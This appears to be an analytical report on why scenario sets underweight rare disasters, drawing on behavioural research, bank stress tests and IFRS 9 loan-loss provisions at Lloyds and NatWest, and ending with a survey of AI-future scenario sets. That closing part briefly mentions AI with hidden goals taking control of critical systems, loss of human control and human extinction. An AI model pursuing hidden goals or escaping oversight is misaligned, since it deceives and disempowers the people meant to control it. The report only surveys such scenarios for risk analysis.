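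### How description changes a probability

Support theory offers a more general explanation of these results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. When someone compares possibility A with possibility B, the judged probability of A is

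P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A is a broad description that covers A₁ and A₂, naming the two parts usually increases the support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose the lender's chief risk officer is judging the chance that something other than house prices will make the bank fail. The phrase "some other shock" has a support of 2, and "no such shock" has 98, so she puts the chance at 2%. A colleague then replaces "some other shock" with a funding freeze, a large fraud and a cyberattack. If each of these has a support of 2, the total is 6, and her estimate rises to 6 out of 104, or nearly 6%, even though she has learned nothing new about the bank.

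If the colleague instead lists several distinct ways for the bank to prosper, support for "no such shock" rises and the judged chance of a shock falls. A set with three detailed good scenarios and one vague bad one could therefore make the bad one seem less likely than it would alone.

Support theory explains why a vague residual row tends to get too little weight, but it doesn't establish which of the risk officer's two estimates is better. Naming the shocks may have reminded her of real dangers, or it may have made remote ones seem more likely than they are.

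The theory also has exceptions. It implies that the probabilities a person gives to an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. A total below 100% means that the person gave both descriptions too little weight, which the original formula doesn't allow.

### The pull towards equal shares

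The number of scenarios in a set can also affect their weights. According to *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005), people assigning probabilities to a list of events seem to start by giving each event an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this partition dependence because the probabilities depend on how someone divided up the possibilities.

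*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the judgement as a blend of the two influences. If n is the number of listed events and λ is the strength of the pull, then

stated probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × probability from the evidence

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% probability of a housing slump, the list has four scenarios, and λ, the weight on an equal split among them, is 0.2 (an invented value). The slump's probability becomes 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 2%, or 6.6%. With ten scenarios on the list, it becomes 3.6%. A funding freeze that isn't on the list has a probability of zero in both cases.

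Partition dependence tends to give a rare catastrophe too much weight once it has its own row. But it can give bad outcomes as a whole too little weight if the forecaster splits the good outcomes into many rows and lumps the bad ones into a single row that should get more than an equal share.

A pull toward equal shares is therefore a poor explanation for Lehman's 5% weight on a housing meltdown in 2005, if that weight was too low. With five scenarios, an equal share was 20%, so any pull toward it would have raised the meltdown's weight. The weights that Moody's Analytics gave its AI scenarios in 2026 (25%, 20% and 15%, with 40% left over) are closer to equal shares, but we can't tell from the weights alone whether they came from this pull or from what the forecasters believed.

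Even a change of wording can change the probability people give. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Answers moved towards one half when the wording made people think of two possibilities, that Sunday would or wouldn't be the hottest, and towards one seventh when it made them think of seven days. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found support for the effect but calls it "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected". The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

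### Rare dangers that people overrate

People don't always underestimate rare disasters. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge how often 41 causes of death occurred. In one version, they told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other 40 causes.

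The participants overestimated most of the rare causes. They estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, when the actual figure was 2, and 564 from tornadoes, when it was 99. They underestimated the common ones, estimating 1,476 deaths from diabetes when the actual figure was about 39,000. Uncertainty alone explains part of this pattern, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle of the range, which is too high for rare events and too low for common ones.

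Vivid events also got higher estimates than dull ones with similar death tolls. Two US newspapers printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The participants' errors closely followed the newspapers' coverage. Newspapers may distort people's judgements, or editors may print what people already care about. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that telling people to avoid these biases didn't help.

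Discussing a remote danger can have the same effect as reading about it. In the 1970s, researchers who worked on recombinant DNA warned publicly about the hypothetical risk of releasing new organisms. Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in the field soon regretted the warnings, because the scarier the scenario, the more publicity it received. For the same reason, a catastrophe that forecasters describe in detail could get more weight than it deserves.

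People also act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. They typically regard a 5% chance of losing $100 as about as bad as losing $8 for certain, though the average loss is only $5. This doesn't change the expected loss calculated from a scenario set, because the spreadsheet multiplies each loss by its stated probability. It does affect how worried a board is when it reads the results.

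### Learning from a quiet decade

The pattern reverses when people learn about a rare event by experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave students pairs of gambles to choose between. One group read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other group learned about them by clicking two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles. They could click as many times as they liked before choosing.

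In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the options, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled outcomes.

Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times in all, so might have drawn from the risky gamble seven times. If a large loss has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, the chance of never seeing it in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The students weren't necessarily reasoning badly, since nearly half would have had no sign that the large loss existed.

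Most students see the loss too rarely, but a few see it too often, so it still appears in about 10% of draws when their samples are averaged. Banks' errors don't cancel out this way, because they all live through the same history. If a crisis has a 4% chance of starting each year, a given decade has about a 66% chance of containing none. In such a decade, every bank's recent experience understates the risk.

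Forecasters may therefore give too much weight to a catastrophe that is described in its own row. If they have to remember it themselves after a long quiet period, they will more likely give it too little weight or leave it out. Choosing what to list probably matters more than the later argument about percentages.

### Worst cases bounded by memory

Judgement can also produce a worst case that is too mild. Researchers have often asked people for a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity. If the ranges were wide enough, the true value would fall outside about 2% of them. According to Slovic and colleagues, it falls outside 20% to 50% of them.

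That error is large for a forecaster who sets scenarios by judgement. Suppose the lender's staff choose a bad case and a good case, believing there is a 1% chance of an outcome worse than the bad case and a 1% chance of one better than the good case. If outcomes fall outside this range 20% of the time, split evenly between the two ends, the chance of an outcome worse than the bad case is 10%.

Experts make this mistake too. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the actual height, and none of the seven ranges did. All seven predictions were for the same embankment, so the result is closer to one independent miss than to seven.

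People are also overconfident about particular claims. When participants judged which of two causes of death was more common, they were right only 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. A 20-minute lecture on probability helped only somewhat. After it, participants still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and were right on 83% of those.

Field evidence suggests that ranges are too narrow partly because people judge possible losses by recent experience. Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains, and wrote in 1962 that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Purchases of earthquake insurance similarly rose sharply after an earthquake, then fell as memories faded.

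The flood-plain residents had floods in mind but assumed that the next one would be no bigger than the last. The equivalent error in a scenario set is a worst case that is too mild. The mortgage analysts had a similar problem because they lacked data on falling house prices, whereas a flood-plain resident may have a longer record available and not use it.

### Disaster myopia

The same habits can affect a whole banking system. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of very rare shocks with very large effects. They wrote after the 1982 debt crisis, when several developing countries had trouble repaying heavy borrowing from foreign banks.

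Two mental shortcuts produce the myopia. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a shock seems less likely the longer ago the last one happened. Under the threshold heuristic, they treat a probability as zero once it falls below some low level, because managers have limited attention. A severe scenario would thus lose weight each year and eventually drop out of the scenario set.

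Lowering the estimate after years without a crisis can be reasonable, because those years are evidence that crises are rare. If an event hasn't happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% after ten years and 2.4% after forty. The estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the second shortcut is harder to defend than the first.

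Foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s show how misleading a decade with few missed payments can be. Of about 800 issues, only two had any interruption in payments during the decade. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were in some degree of default.

Citibank's losses on foreign loans averaged 0.29% from 1971 to 1980, compared with 0.70% on domestic loans, so foreign lending looked safer. By the end of 1982, eight of the ten largest US banks had each lent more than their entire equity to five troubled countries combined, and three of the eight had lent more than twice their equity.

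Guttentag and Herring describe several conditions that let such lending grow, including competition. Suppose a debt crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year and would cost a bank 30% of its foreign loans. A prudent bank needs an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest to cover the expected loss. A rival that ignores the risk can undercut it by 1.2 points, and has a 66% chance of going ten years without a crisis. By then the prudent bank may have lost most of its customers.

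Many banks also believed they could stop lending before a crisis. They made short-term loans so they could refuse to renew them if a country's prospects worsened. This can work for one well-informed bank, but not for all of them, because a country usually can't repay most of its debt at once. If the best-informed banks tried to leave, they would probably start the crisis they were trying to avoid.

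Pay and the hope of a government rescue also weakened the incentive to investigate. Loan officers earned more by lending more, and many would have changed jobs before the loans went bad. A bank that took the same risks as its peers could expect help if they all got into trouble at once.

Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a shock, because the true probability remains unknown. They look for symptoms. During the 1970s, banks routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on how much those countries already owed, which is hard to explain if the banks were seriously estimating the chance of default. Interest rates are another clue. Edwards used them to infer what lenders believed about five Latin American borrowers between 1976 and 1980. The implied chance of default rose significantly only for Venezuela, and it fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay.

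The two economists had also warned in May 1980, more than two years before the crisis, that the chance of a shock was rising. Their warning is better evidence than the crisis itself because it shows that an outsider could see some of the danger beforehand. But it doesn't show which of the possible causes was responsible, since a bank might have seen the danger and lent anyway because it expected a rescue.

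Property lending raises the same difficulty. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, reports that Herring and Wachter found evidence of disaster myopia in banks' real-estate loans. It adds that such optimism can last because investors who think offices are overpriced have no organised market in which to bet against them, and new buildings can take two to eight years to become available. Sceptics therefore have little effect on prices during a boom.

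### A model of neglected risk

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models what happens to a market if investors want safe assets and think only about the most likely outcomes, ignoring an unlikely one completely.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate their mechanism. A pool of loans will pay 100 if the economy grows, 80 in a downturn and 50 in a severe recession, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%. Investors consider only the first two outcomes, so a bank can sell them claims promising 80 that they regard as perfectly safe. The pool can guarantee only 50, so the bank has sold 60% more "safe" claims than the pool can support.

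The neglected recession makes little difference to the average payoff. Investors lose 30 in 5% of cases, an expected loss of 1.5, or less than 2% of the promised 80. But they bought the claim because they thought they couldn't lose money on it.

Then bad news arrives, and the probabilities change to 20% for growth, 45% for a downturn and 35% for a severe recession. The recession is now one of the two most likely outcomes, so investors start to consider it and realise that the claim might pay only 50. Those who wanted safety try to sell. The claim is still worth 69.5 on average, but few buyers are willing to take the risk, and those who are have limited money. With so many claims for sale, the price can fall well below 69.5.

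The market is fragile even if nobody has borrowed to invest, because banks created too many claims while people overlooked the risk of a recession. More demand for safe assets makes the problem worse by encouraging banks to create more of these claims.

This is the clearest example of a case being left out, because the recession has no weight until the news arrives. It fits the valuation of CDOs before 2008 fairly well, since those analysts relied on data without a nationwide fall in house prices, but it doesn't fit the Lehman analysts, who described a meltdown and gave it a 5% probability. The investors who bought the highest-rated securities may never have seen a table like Lehman's, so they could have overlooked a meltdown that the Lehman analysts had included.

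The model shows that neglecting severe cases could lead investors to rush into supposedly safe securities and then rush out. But the neglect is an assumption of the model, and other causes could produce a similar boom and bust. For example, bankers who knew about the recession but expected to collect their bonuses first would also have created too many of these securities.

### Why banks ran mild tests

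A banker's remark at a private seminar suggests that some of them did know. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described it in a 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. A few years before the crisis, the Bank and the UK's financial regulator had asked firms which stresses they routinely tested. The stresses were very modest, and the officials asked why.

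One of the bankers present said that individuals and teams had no incentive to run severe tests and show them to management. If a shock that severe happened, the banker said, they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank and others in the same trouble.

Suppose a severe stress test would lead a bank to hold more capital, which would cut a manager's bonus by $100,000 in every normal year. In a crisis, the manager would lose their job whether or not the bank had run the test. The manager would therefore lose money by running the test and never benefit from it, whether the yearly chance of a crisis is 1% or 10%, so a better estimate of that chance wouldn't persuade the manager to run it.

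Such incentives make the worst case too mild, and can do so even when everyone involved knows better. The evidence is one banker's remark, as an official remembered it, but it deserves some weight because it went against the banker's own interest. Incentives also can't be the whole explanation, because the Federal Reserve Board's staff had no trading bonuses to protect in December 2007 and their worst scenario was still too mild.

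Haldane gives two other causes, one of which is disaster myopia. The UK economy was unusually calm from October 1998 to June 2007, a period he calls the Golden Decade. Over the long run, growth had varied about four times as much as in those years, and unemployment about five times as much. Risk models needed large amounts of detailed data, which mostly came from recent years, so their estimates reflected the calm period.

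The UK regulator required banks to simulate a stress expected only once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst growth in the previous 25 years was −1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year result over the full historical record was −3.8%. Even in an unchanging economy, a shock with a 4% yearly chance would be missing from about 36% of 25-year periods. A bank that takes its worst case from the previous 25 years will therefore often choose one that is too mild.

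The longer record may not be the better guide, since some of Haldane's data go back to the 17th century and economies have changed since then. Guttentag and Herring make this point about economic shocks in general, contrasting them with floods on a plain whose shape and climate stay the same. But an analyst who doubts that old data still apply has reason to be less certain and so to widen the range, whereas the banks' models used the short record and produced very precise results.

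Haldane estimated how much a firm would have undercharged in mid-2007 for insurance against falls in UK share prices if it had set its prices from the Golden Decade alone. For insurance against a halving of share prices, it would have charged roughly a tenth of what the long record implied. The error would have been smaller for insurance that paid out on any fall from current prices, which the firm would have underpriced by about 45%.

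Haldane's remaining cause concerns losses that spread between firms. A bank may know who owes it money but can't easily find out who owes money to its debtors. It may also assume that its different holdings won't all fall together, though in a crisis they tend to. When he measured the risk of UK banks given that other institutions were also under stress, the typical figure rose by about 40%.

This understates the loss, as central banks' linear models can. The evidence here is stronger than for the psychological causes, because the rise in correlations during the crisis can be seen in market data without guessing what anyone believed.

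### What counts as plausible

Supervisors and risk managers often ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". Without the plausibility requirement, a committee could spend its time on asteroid strikes, and a board that receives absurd scenarios may stop reading the sensible ones. The recombinant DNA debate also suggests that vivid speculation can crowd out evidence.

"Plausible" can mean easy to believe or reasonably probable, and these often differ. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is only about 3%. A long and convincing account of a moderate recession may therefore describe a less probable future than the bare statement "the bank fails for some reason".

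People can also reject a disaster scenario because it seems to need too many coincidences, even when a single cause could produce all the failures. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, because the electrical cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together. Someone who had given each system a 1% chance of failing and assumed the failures were independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion, and probably dismissed it as implausible.

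When a committee tests scenarios for plausibility, it can remove a catastrophe or replace it with a milder version that is easier to accept. The test does the most harm when people judge plausibility by familiarity, as Kates's flood-plain residents did when they couldn't imagine a flood larger than any they had seen. Exercises that start from failure and work backwards can counter this.

The evidence that plausibility tests remove scenarios from real scenario sets is mostly indirect. Direct evidence would be a record of which scenarios an institution rejected and why, but the Federal Reserve, for example, didn't keep such a record systematically.

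## Do the scenarios behind bank loan-loss provisions cover severe outcomes?

Lloyds and NatWest, two large UK banks, decide how much to set aside for bad loans using scenarios that include severe recessions but not catastrophes, meaning loan losses large enough to use up a bank's capital. At Lloyds, the severe scenario has a weight of 10% and adds about 8% to the money set aside.

### What the accounting rule requires

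A loan-loss provision is money a bank deducts from its profits now to cover loans it expects to go bad later. Under an earlier accounting rule, IAS 39, banks generally recorded a provision only after there was evidence that a loss had occurred. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) records that the financial crisis that began in 2007 made replacing IAS 39 more urgent. The IASB published the replacement, IFRS 9, in July 2014, and the European Commission (2016) adopted it for the European Union in November 2016.

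Paragraph 5.5.17 of IFRS 9, as quoted by the IFRS Foundation, requires banks to estimate loan losses as "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount" by evaluating a range of possible outcomes. "Unbiased" rules out deliberate caution as well as optimism. If the evidence supports a 2% probability of a depression, a bank shouldn't weight it at 20% to be safe, or at zero to simplify the calculation. However, the standard doesn't require banks to list every possible scenario.

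The usual calculation for a loan is

expected loss = Σ wₛ × PDₛ × LGDₛ × EADₛ

The sum runs over the scenarios s, and wₛ is the weight of each. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt the bank fails to recover after a default, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed when the borrower defaults. The bank computes this sum for each future period and discounts the results, because a loss in three years costs less in today's money.

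The explainer *IFRS 9 impairment* calculates the expected loss on a loan in a single scenario. In one year of the loan, the borrower would owe $64,500 and have a 3% chance of defaulting, and the lender would lose 80% of the balance in a default. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $1,548, or about $1,230 after discounting. The expected loss over the loan's whole life is $6,722, of which $2,224 comes from defaults in the first 12 months.

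That difference matters because IFRS 9 sorts loans into three stages. For a Stage 1 loan, the bank counts only losses from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the loan was made, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank counts losses from defaults over the loan's whole life. Loans that have defaulted are in Stage 3. Moving the example loan from Stage 1 to Stage 2 would triple its provision.

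A provision based on a single base case would usually be too low, because loan losses rise more when conditions worsen than they fall when conditions improve. Lloyds Banking Group (2026) estimates that a house-price index 10 percentage points lower would add £261 million to its mortgage provisions, while one 10 points higher would reduce them by only £172 million. If the two were equally likely, a provision based on the middle path would be about £45 million too low.

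### What a 10% weight adds at Lloyds

Lloyds uses four scenarios. For each one, the table shows the provision the bank would need at the end of 2025 if it put all the weight on that scenario.

| Scenario | Weight | Total provision | Mortgage provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 30% | £2,466m | £341m |
| Base case | 30% | £2,862m | £510m |
| Downside | 30% | £3,672m | £937m |
| Severe downside | 10% | £5,275m | £1,943m |
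| Weighted result | 100% | £3,228m | £731m |

Without the severe downside, the other three scenarios would have equal weights and an average provision of £3,000 million. Including the severe downside at its 10% weight adds 10% × (5,275 − 3,000), or £228 million. Doubling its weight to 20%, and reducing the others in proportion, would add another £228 million.

Mortgages account for more than half of the increase. The severe downside raises the mortgage provision by 23%, from £596 million to £731 million, because mortgage losses in that scenario are nearly four times as large as in the base case. Credit-card losses rise by only about a third. A mortgage lender can usually recover most of its money by selling the home, but it recovers less once house prices fall far enough.

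Lloyds Banking Group also publishes how much its mortgage customers owe relative to the value of their homes. At the end of 2025, almost none owed more than their home was worth. A uniform 20% fall in house prices would put about 14% of the mortgage book in that position, and a 30% fall would put about 30% there. A worst case that stopped at a 20% fall would therefore miss a rapid increase in the loans most likely to produce large losses.

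A catastrophe would cause much larger losses than any of the four scenarios. Lloyds had £32.9 billion of common equity, the highest-quality form of bank capital. If there were a 1% chance of loan losses exceeding the provision by that amount, including this outcome would add about £329 million, or 10%, to the provision. A 0.1% chance would add only about £33 million.

If the catastrophe has a 1% probability, omitting it would distort the provision more than omitting the severe downside would. But even a correctly calculated provision would set aside only £329 million for an extra loss of £32.9 billion, so the bank would still need capital to survive the catastrophe.

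### How NatWest sets its weights

NatWest Group's *2025 Annual Report and Accounts* explains in more detail how a bank chooses its scenarios. The provisions in this table exclude loans that had already defaulted, so the totals aren't comparable with Lloyds' totals.

| Scenario | Weight | Unemployment, 2027 average | House prices, change in 2026 | Bank of England rate, 2027 average | Provision at 100% weight |
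|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 22.4% | 4.1% | +7.8% | 4.0% | £1,186m |
| Base case | 45.0% | 5.2% | +3.4% | 3.25% | £1,301m |
| Downside | 19.5% | 6.1% | −1.2% | 2.0% | £1,464m |
| Extreme downside | 13.1% | 8.1% | −13.1% | 0.2% | £2,660m |
| Actual provision | 100% | 5.5% | +1.3% | 2.8% | £1,410m |

In NatWest's extreme downside scenario, unemployment peaks at 8.5%, house prices fall by 25.9% and share prices fall by almost half. The house-price fall is nearly the same as in the hypothetical lender's slump, but NatWest gives its scenario a weight of 13.1%, compared with the lender's 5%. These figures suggest that NatWest does not treat a severe recession as a remote possibility.

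Even the worst scenario may be too mild. NatWest Group describes unemployment in its extreme downside scenario as close to previous peaks. Its figure matches the UK's 2011 peak of about 8.5% but is well below the nearly 12% reached in 1984.

A generous weight can partly compensate for this, as the large outer weights do in Keefer and Bodily's three-point rule. How well it works here depends on how quickly losses grow beyond the extreme downside, and the four provisions in the table don't show that.

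NatWest first sets the base case's weight by judgement. It then compares the path of economic output in each of the other scenarios with 1,000 simulated paths to find its percentile, and uses the percentiles to set the remaining weights. (Moody's Analytics also places its scenarios by percentile.) The simulations help set the weights, but NatWest calculates the provision from only the four chosen scenarios.

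Banks use different numbers of scenarios. *UK banks' ECL scenarios vary*, a news report published when NatWest was still called RBS, lists four at Lloyds, five each at Barclays and RBS, and six at HSBC. NatWest has since dropped to four, and its trading arm, NatWest Markets (2026), was still using that set at the end of June. Using more scenarios doesn't necessarily cover more of the tail, since the extra scenarios may all lie between the existing ones.

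### The pandemic and manual adjustments

Setting weights by economic output assumes that output is a good guide to how bad a future will be for the bank. The Covid-19 pandemic showed that this assumption can be wrong. UK output fell by about 10% in 2020, compared with at most 3.8% in NatWest's current extreme downside scenario. Yet unemployment peaked at a little over 5%, because the government paid most of the wages of millions of people who couldn't work.

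A scenario like NatWest's would have been far too mild on output for 2020 and too severe on unemployment. UK banks raised their provisions sharply that year and released some of the money in 2021, when many of the expected defaults hadn't happened. These releases are weak evidence that the banks' scenarios covered the tail, because government support prevented much of the loss the banks would otherwise have had to cover.

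Models based on earlier recessions couldn't account for a shutdown combined with such large support, so banks had to adjust the results by hand, and they still do in calmer times. NatWest Group makes "post-model adjustments" when managers think a model's provision is too low, and committees review them. These adjustments can allow for a risk that isn't in the data, but they can also make the published sensitivities harder to interpret, because NatWest didn't automatically recalculate its adjustments for economic uncertainty when it gave each scenario full weight.

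### A severe recession with little effect on mortgages

A provision can include a severe scenario without counting all of its losses. At the end of 2025, about 91% of the loans in NatWest's calculation were in Stage 1, for which the bank counted only defaults during 2026. In its extreme downside scenario, unemployment averages 6.1% in 2026, compared with 5.4% in the base case. Unemployment peaks in late 2027 and house prices reach their lowest point in 2028, so much of the damage comes after the 12 months counted for Stage 1 loans.

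If NatWest Group put all the weight on the extreme downside scenario, its provision on £198 billion of mortgages that haven't defaulted would rise from £78 million to £98 million. That £20 million increase seems small for a recession in which house prices fall by a quarter. But in this scenario the Bank of England also cuts interest rates almost to zero, which would help many borrowers keep paying.

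At Lloyds, putting all the weight on the severe downside would raise the mortgage provision by £1.2 billion. Its mortgage book is about 1.6 times as large as NatWest's, so size explains little of the difference. Lloyds also includes loans that have already defaulted, and losses on these grow much larger when house prices fall and the bank recovers less from selling the homes. The estimated loss can therefore depend heavily on what a bank includes in the calculation, and the difference doesn't show that NatWest's model is wrong.

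The stages can also make the actual provision lower than the weighted average of the provisions for each scenario. For NatWest's four scenarios, that average is £1,485 million, £75 million more than its actual provision. A likely reason is that more loans move to Stage 2 when the extreme downside gets full weight. Stage 2 loans then double from £38 billion to £76 billion, and each loan that moves needs a provision for its whole life.

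Lloyds assigns each loan to a stage using its probability-weighted average chance of default across all the scenarios. If NatWest does the same, a loan that would move to Stage 2 in a severe recession may stay in Stage 1 because its average risk hasn't risen enough. This resembles the hypothetical lender's mistake of averaging house prices before calculating losses. The provision for such a loan includes the recession's higher default rates, weighted by probability, but not the extra lifetime losses that the bank would have to recognise if the recession became its forecast.

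Lloyds Banking Group's published provision for its severe downside scenario, £5,275 million, is probably too low. The bank keeps every loan in its current stage when it calculates this figure. It also says that a worse base case generates a harsher downside and severe downside. If a recession as bad as today's severe downside arrived, the bank would move more loans to Stage 2 and add still worse scenarios to the set. Its provision could therefore rise well above £5,275 million before most borrowers had defaulted.

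### A recession with high interest rates

NatWest's four scenarios for the end of 2025 have a clearer omission, because none of them includes high inflation that forces interest rates up and leaves borrowers struggling with their payments. The Bank of England's interest rate averaged 4.24% in 2025, and it averages no more than 4% in any later year of any scenario. Inflation falls from its 2025 peak of 3.8% in all four. Yet NatWest Group lists market interest rates among the main influences on losses from mortgages and unsecured personal loans.

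By the end of 2025, NatWest had dropped the previous year's version of its downside scenario, in which inflation peaked at 6.1% in early 2026. The energy shock from the Middle East came within months.

In 2025, Lloyds Banking Group also stopped adjusting inflation and interest rates by hand in its severe downside scenario. It cites this as one reason the share of its mortgages in Stage 2 fell from 11.6% to 10.2%, which suggests that the adjustments had made the scenario harsher. The mortgage provision in the severe downside fell by a quarter over the year, compared with 10% in the base case, though better repayment by customers and other changes also contributed.

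Both decisions may have been reasonable despite the energy shock, because inflation had been falling back towards its target and a bank can't keep a separate scenario for every past danger. The omission may also have had little effect on the provision. If NatWest had added a rate-shock scenario with a 5% probability and the same losses as its extreme downside, its provision would have risen by roughly £63 million, or 4%.

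Changing the weights on a set of scenarios can't account for a kind of recession that none of them includes. Deloitte's *All clear to hold on tight the rollercoaster just set off again* reports that UK lenders moved weight towards their base and downside scenarios at the end of 2025. Both of NatWest's downside scenarios had interest rates falling, so adding weight to either would also have added weight to falling rates. Deloitte describes lenders' later response to the changing outlook as cautious.

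### Does capital cover the rest?

The main defence of these scenario sets is that provisions are meant to cover the losses a bank expects on average, while capital covers losses well above that average. Supervisors use stress tests to check that banks have enough capital. On this view, a provision shouldn't be large enough to cover a depression.

The Bank of England's 2025 stress test supports this defence, because it covered the kind of recession that NatWest's provisioning scenarios left out. In the test's scenario, as Lloyds Banking Group describes it, a global supply shock cuts UK output by 5% while inflation and unemployment rise and interest rates reach 8%. Lloyds passed without having to strengthen its capital, and the Bank concluded that the UK banking system was well capitalised.

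Lloyds could also absorb the severe downside in its own set of scenarios. Raising its provision from the weighted figure to the severe one would cost about £2 billion, less than a third of its 2025 pre-tax profit. Its common equity was 14% of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk), or 13.2% after a planned share buyback, compared with a requirement of about 12%. After the buyback, its equity would exceed the requirement by about £2.8 billion, which is more than the extra provision.

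Capital rules also limit the harm from a provision that is too low. For much of its lending, a UK bank must separately estimate expected losses under these rules. If the provision is below that estimate, the bank deducts the difference from its capital. Lloyds deducted £631 million at the end of 2025, up from £270 million a year earlier. For the loans this rule covers, a higher provision would reduce profit but also the deduction, so an error in the scenario weights can change capital by less than it changes the provision.

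Other tests cover risks that loan-loss calculations leave out. NatWest Group tests whether it could keep paying out cash if investors lost confidence in it, if a shock hit the whole market, or if both happened at once. The freeze in short-term funding that the hypothetical lender overlooked would belong in a test like this. NatWest also runs reverse stress tests, which start by assuming that its business has failed.

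The division is sensible, but passing a stress test doesn't make a provision unbiased. If a supply shock has a 5% probability, IFRS 9 requires the provision to reflect 5% of its cost, even if the bank has enough capital to survive it. Leaving it out makes reported profits slightly too high in every year without a shock. For the two banks here, the likely error is a few per cent of the provision, unless they have missed an outcome far worse than their current scenarios.

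The provisions and the stress tests may also share mistakes. NatWest Group normally uses its stress-test models to build economic forecasts into the default probabilities behind its provisions, and it chooses the economic variables for both in the same way. If those models understate how many borrowers default in a deep recession, the provisions and the loss estimates in the bank's own capital tests will both be too low. The extra capital then offers less protection than it seems to, because the bank sized it using the same faulty estimates.

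Supervisors can challenge these estimates with their own scenarios and analysis, but those scenarios also have a limit on severity. A bank that passes a test with a 5% fall in output might fail after an 8% fall. The stress test gives no probability for either fall, and the provisioning scenarios include nothing that severe. A reader of the accounts can find the weight on the severe recession and the pass mark for the stress test, but not the probability that losses will exceed the bank's capital.

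## Do published scenarios of AI's future include catastrophe?

Most published scenarios of AI's future leave out catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Of six scenario sets from 2025 and 2026, one includes human extinction, another describes AI systems that could go on to threaten human existence, and four have no comparable scenario.

Leaving out catastrophe isn't always a mistake, because scenario sets cover different subjects. Some describe how fast AI might improve, while others describe how it might affect people and the economy. A set about speed can range from no further progress to AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything without describing any consequences.

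*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, covers how fast AI could progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups how likely three speeds of AI progress were and how each would affect the US economy. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, sketches paths for US living standards. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models growth and jobs for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI developer Anthropic. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help officials test their policies. Moody's Analytics presented the sixth set in February 2026.

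| Set | Base case | Weights | Most extreme or worst case | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | None | None | AI surpasses the best humans at most or all tasks | Outside the subject, which is AI's abilities |
| Karger and colleagues | None | Economists: slow 39%, moderate 47%, rapid 14% | Rapid progress, with far fewer people in work by 2050 | No scenario for it |
| Wynne and Derr | AI adds 0.3 points a year to productivity growth for a decade | No figures, but not "much weight" on either extreme | Human extinction | Included |
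| Korinek and colleagues | None | None | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed in 2030 | Excluded by stated scope |
| Government Office for Science | None | None | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems | Included as a possible later result |
| Moody's Analytics | Baseline, at most 40% | AI disappoints 25%, job upheaval 20%, productivity boom 15% | AI disappoints, or the job market is upended | No named scenario for it |

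### Scenarios of speed

Hobbs and colleagues describe four classes of scenario for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI in each class on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. If progress accelerates, AI scores 5 on seven of the abilities and 4 on the two physical ones. In a more speculative variant, superintelligence, AI scores above 5 on those seven. They describe what superintelligent systems could do and how developers might build them, but not how the systems would affect other people.

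Accelerating progress could be the best of the four futures or the worst, depending on whether people keep control of the systems. The ability scores would be the same either way, so it is hard to say which end of the set is the bad one.

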